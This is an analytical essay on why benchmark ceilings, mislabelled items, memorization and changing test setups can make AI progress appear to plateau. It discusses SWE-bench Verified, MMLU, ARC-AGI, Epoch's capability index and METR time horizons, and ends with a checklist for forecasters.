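In translation, models often fail to notice that a text contains a difficulty. On the Last Translation Benchmark, they usually succeeded once they had the contributors' rules. The human translations also show that the source usually contains enough information, so these failures look like a limit of method. They are not yet evidence of a plateau, because the benchmark is new and the leading models' results on it still differ widely.

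Oracle scoring could show where these models fail. Researchers could have a model translate each item 100 times and count the items with at least one translation that passes the rules. If most items had one, the model could already produce good translations and would mainly need a better way to choose among them. The test would work best on items with many plausible translations, because when the only difficulty is choosing the gender of two nurses, a model that varies its wording will soon pass by luck.

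## Lessons for forecasting the most advanced models

People who forecast the most advanced AI models often have little more than a series of scores, from tests that few researchers have audited. An invented series shows how misleading that can be. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that the best system's true error rate halves every year, and that the two kinds of error are independent:

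| Year | True error | Observed error | Observed score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 20.2% | 79.8% | – |
| 1 | 8% | 12.6% | 87.4% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 91.2% | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 2% | 6.9% | 93.1% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 1% | 5.95% | 94.05% | 0.95 points |

### A good curve with a bad interpretation

Forecasters often fit an S-curve to scores like these:

score = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))),

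where t is the year, L is the level the curve approaches, k is its steepness and t₀ is its midpoint. The best fit to the five scores has L = 94.7% and passes within 0.1 points of each of them. It predicts a score of 94.4% for the following year. If the true error halves again, the score will be 94.5%, so the forecast of the score is excellent.

The forecaster goes wrong by treating L as a limit on the systems and concluding that they will always fail on at least 5.3% of items. The systems already fail on only 1%, and next year they will fail on 0.5%. A company using this forecast to plan for processing a million documents next year would expect 53,000 mistakes instead of 5,000.

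To repair the forecast, estimate the share of wrong labels η separately, convert each observed error E into a true error with (E − η)/(1 − η), and extend the trend in the converted figures. With η = 5%, this recovers the yearly halving exactly. But small errors in η matter a great deal near the ceiling:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Apparent fall in true error, first year | Apparent fall in true error, last year |
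|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 48% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 52% | 68% |

If an audit's estimate of η is half a point too low, steady progress looks like a slowdown, and if it is half a point too high, steady progress looks like an acceleration. Neither mistake changes the first year's figure much. A forecaster should therefore run the calculation with both a low and a high value of η and give more weight to the years when scores were far from the ceiling.

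Early in a series, before growth slows, S-curves with very different ceilings fit the data about equally well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own measurements.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and its fix counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. The best score rose quickly at first, then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

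OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Problems | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests also check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
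| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the measurement ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by an independent research group, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. The same flat score would therefore be close to the ceiling by OpenAI's count but well below it by Epoch's estimate.

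Models had nevertheless passed some of the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but that was introduced in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about what they had memorized. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem.

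The benchmark therefore both marked correct work as wrong and gave credit for memorized answers. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month gain. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had also solved, so memory could explain all of that gain or very little of it, and extending the trend in either direction would be a guess.

Because the audit started from failures, it also could not find tests that accept faulty repairs among the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it searched for memorized solutions and found fewer and milder cases.

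Even a perfect set of problems can show false progress if the testing method changes. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the tools and limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. A chart combining scores from before and after would show a jump caused by the upgrade.

### Wrong answers in exams for language models

Exams for language models contain many errors too. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. In their sample of virology questions, the figure was 57%. Some of the faulty questions are only unclear, so a flawless model might still score somewhat above 93.5%.

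Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, seems to have a ceiling below 100% in some subjects. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. If so, a flawless model would score about 71% on them. The exam's makers had kept questions on which leading models' answers differed from the official ones. This also tends to select questions whose official answers are wrong.

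### ARC-AGI: low scores that didn't last

Faulty questions are a less likely explanation for a low score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle and at least two solved it, so the measurement ceiling is probably close to 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later (ARC Prize, *Results*).

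Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose even faster. This test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model must explore, learn how the game works, identify the goal and plan how to reach it.

| Date | Model | Same setup for all developers | Setup adapted to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
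| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Part of the early difficulty on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test setup. The Decoder reported that in July the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that let the model keep its reasoning and summarize older material instead of losing it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that fair comparisons require the same setup for everyone.

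Results from a common setup make it easier to compare models, while results from an adapted setup are closer to what a developer can get from a model in practice. ARC Prize now reports both. Mixing them distorts a trend. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives two scores for the same model that are 37 points apart. Anyone who compared July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% would count the benefit of the new setup as progress in the model.

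But scores also rose enormously under the common setup, so the low scores of March were no lasting limit. They said little about progress because the test was too hard for the models of the time. It still is for many models:

| Model, October–November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
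| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |

These models differ by up to 24 points on ARC-AGI-2 but by only about 5 on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could make large improvements to one of them and still see an almost flat ARC-AGI-3 score. A test score can also stay near zero because models really aren't improving at what it measures, so not every low score will soon rise.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around the short life of individual tests is to join many of them into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that researchers can compare models from periods in which no single test could separate them all. The formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

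expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the fit generally gives it a higher difficulty. Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

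A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72%. A rise from 120 to 130 would take the score only from 0.5% to 3.8%, and a rise from 170 to 180 would add half a percentage point.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and growth of 14 points a year from there would give about 167 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, a figure also shown on Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data. The record was above the projection, so by this measure there was no slowdown.

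Bad items can distort the index because the formula lets the expected score approach 100%. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, a flawless model scores about 95%, which the formula treats as the score of a model with limited capability. The table applies the formula to the invented series from the start of this section, assuming a slope of 0.08:

| Period | Gain in capability, from true errors | Gain in capability, from observed scores |
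|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to 1 | 9.8 points | 7.0 points |
| Year 1 to 2 | 9.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Year 2 to 3 | 8.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Year 3 to 4 | 8.8 points | 2.0 points |

Capability rises at a nearly constant pace, but in the observed scores its growth appears to slow by more than two-thirds by the last year. One such benchmark would distort the real index much less, because the other benchmarks also help estimate each model's capability. The risk of distortion is greater if many of the benchmarks approach their ceilings together.

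To avoid uninformative scores, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This rule doesn't account for benchmarks whose ceiling is below 90%. If a model can't honestly score above 84% on SWE-bench Verified, a score of 81% counts as informative even though it is almost at the maximum. Multiplying the expected score by 1 − η would solve the problem for any benchmark with a reliable audit.

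Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress, so claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall depend on the choice of scale. This objection is weaker against claims of a complete halt, because new models that are no better than old ones will score no higher on any sound scale.

### Time horizons

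METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a logistic curve to success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model is likely to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

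This scale has no built-in maximum, but a fixed set of tasks limits how high a measurement can go. When a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, but the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had human completion times that were measured rather than estimated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

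In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, although the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

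The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so the uncertainty about this one model covered more than a year of progress. METR could have missed a slowdown that lasted for months or, as Understanding AI pointed out in April, measured an acceleration that never happened. Estimates near the ceiling were also more sensitive to the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

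In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forecaster who took the trouble with the old tasks as a sign of a plateau would have been wrong.

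Broken tasks lower the measured horizon, especially if the required success rate is high. Suppose a model truly succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks, and the same share of tasks at every length is impossible to pass. The table shows where the observed success rate crosses each threshold:

| Broken tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 60 minutes |
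| 5% | 4.4 hours | 43 minutes |
| 16% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |

If 2% of tasks are broken, a model would have no horizon at a required success rate of 99%. But if broken tasks are equally common at every length and the models' curves have the same shape, every model's 50% horizon shrinks by the same proportion, so the doubling time stays the same. If the longest tasks are broken more often, better models' horizons shrink by a larger proportion, which would look like a slowdown.

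Errors in the human times also seem to affect the level of the time horizons more than the trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

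Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the underlying ability improved steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly through the first range and then more slowly, even though progress in capability had not slowed.

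### Is the comparison with older tasks fair?

There are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about today's leading models from speech recognition, image classification and translation. All three are narrow tasks. Speech recognition can't improve beyond a perfect transcript, whereas there is no obvious limit to what a general-purpose model could learn to do. All three are also scored against human opinions, while much of the work that developers now use to test models has answers a machine can check, such as a program that must run or a formal proof. When GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, no human label could have hidden the achievement.

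The last argument is strong for formal proofs, because a proof checker verifies every step. It is weaker for most other automatic checks, because people have to write them. SWE-bench Verified used automatic tests, and three experts reviewed each problem before its release, but at least 82 of the 500 problems were still seriously flawed. Even with a proof checker, someone must first translate the problem into formal language, and a mistake in the translation can make a proof of the wrong statement count as a success.

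Machine-checked tests can also make progress look broader than it is. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests also had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

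Results from real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the internal data. The two datasets cover different tasks, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's results, but they do show the risk of applying a trend from neat, self-contained tasks to ordinary office work.

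When people have to judge the answers, measurement has the same problems as in translation. Raters may miss subtle errors, prefer a familiar style or become stricter over time. A count of useful evaluation designs also has a floor. If the count is zero for two generations of models, the second may still have come much closer to producing a design that the staff would use.

The older tasks therefore help show how tests of advanced models can fail, but they are a poor guide to whether or when those models will plateau. Speech recognition and translation each relied on one approach for years before neural networks replaced it, but that history gives no timetable for general-purpose models.

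### A checklist for forecasters

1. Decide whether the forecast is about a score or about what systems can do. An S-curve may be fine for the score. For what systems can do, convert the scores to true error rates first.

2. Look for an audit of the benchmark, and check whether the reviewers sampled successes as well as failures. If there is no audit, try several plausible ceilings and report how much the forecast changes.

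3. Give most weight to scores in the middle of the usable range. Scores near zero or near the ceiling hardly move even when capability changes a lot.

4. Compare models with the same tools, time limits and scoring software. Keep results from each developer's preferred setup in a separate series.

5. Compare gains on old tasks with gains on tasks that nobody had published when the models finished training.

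6. When a new test replaces an old one, run several models on both. Include some older models, since the newest ones may all be near the old test's ceiling.

7. Keep separate forecasts for work that software can check and work that people must judge. Progress in one may run well ahead of the other.

8. Write down in advance which results would change the forecast, and by when.

### What a real slowdown would look like

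Progress comes in jumps, so a short pause is weak evidence of a plateau. On Epoch's index, o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which came out three months earlier. With a trend of 14 points a year, six months without a new record would leave the best score about 7 points behind, and a jump the size of o1's could make up most of that. A year without a record would leave it 14 points behind, which would be much harder to dismiss.

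The table ranks some possible observations by how strongly they would support a slowdown:

| Observation | Strength as evidence of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| One benchmark is flat near its ceiling or near zero | Almost none |
| The best ECI score doesn't rise for six months | Weak |
| Models from several developers barely beat year-old models on new, audited tasks of medium difficulty | Strong |
| The same happens in blind comparisons of real work, and each increase in computing power removes a smaller share of errors than before | Very strong |

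Epoch AI looks for changes in the pace of progress using four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics tests. The time horizons and mathematics scores both rely heavily on answers that software can check, so a forecaster should add at least one measure in which people judge the work.

Public results can also flatten because companies stop releasing their best models or evaluators stop measuring them. METR warns that its published time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models. Determining whether capabilities have really plateaued may require evidence from inside the companies, such as the results of their training experiments.

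METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which is evidence against a current slowdown at that company. But the published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outside forecasters can't check how METR reached that conclusion.
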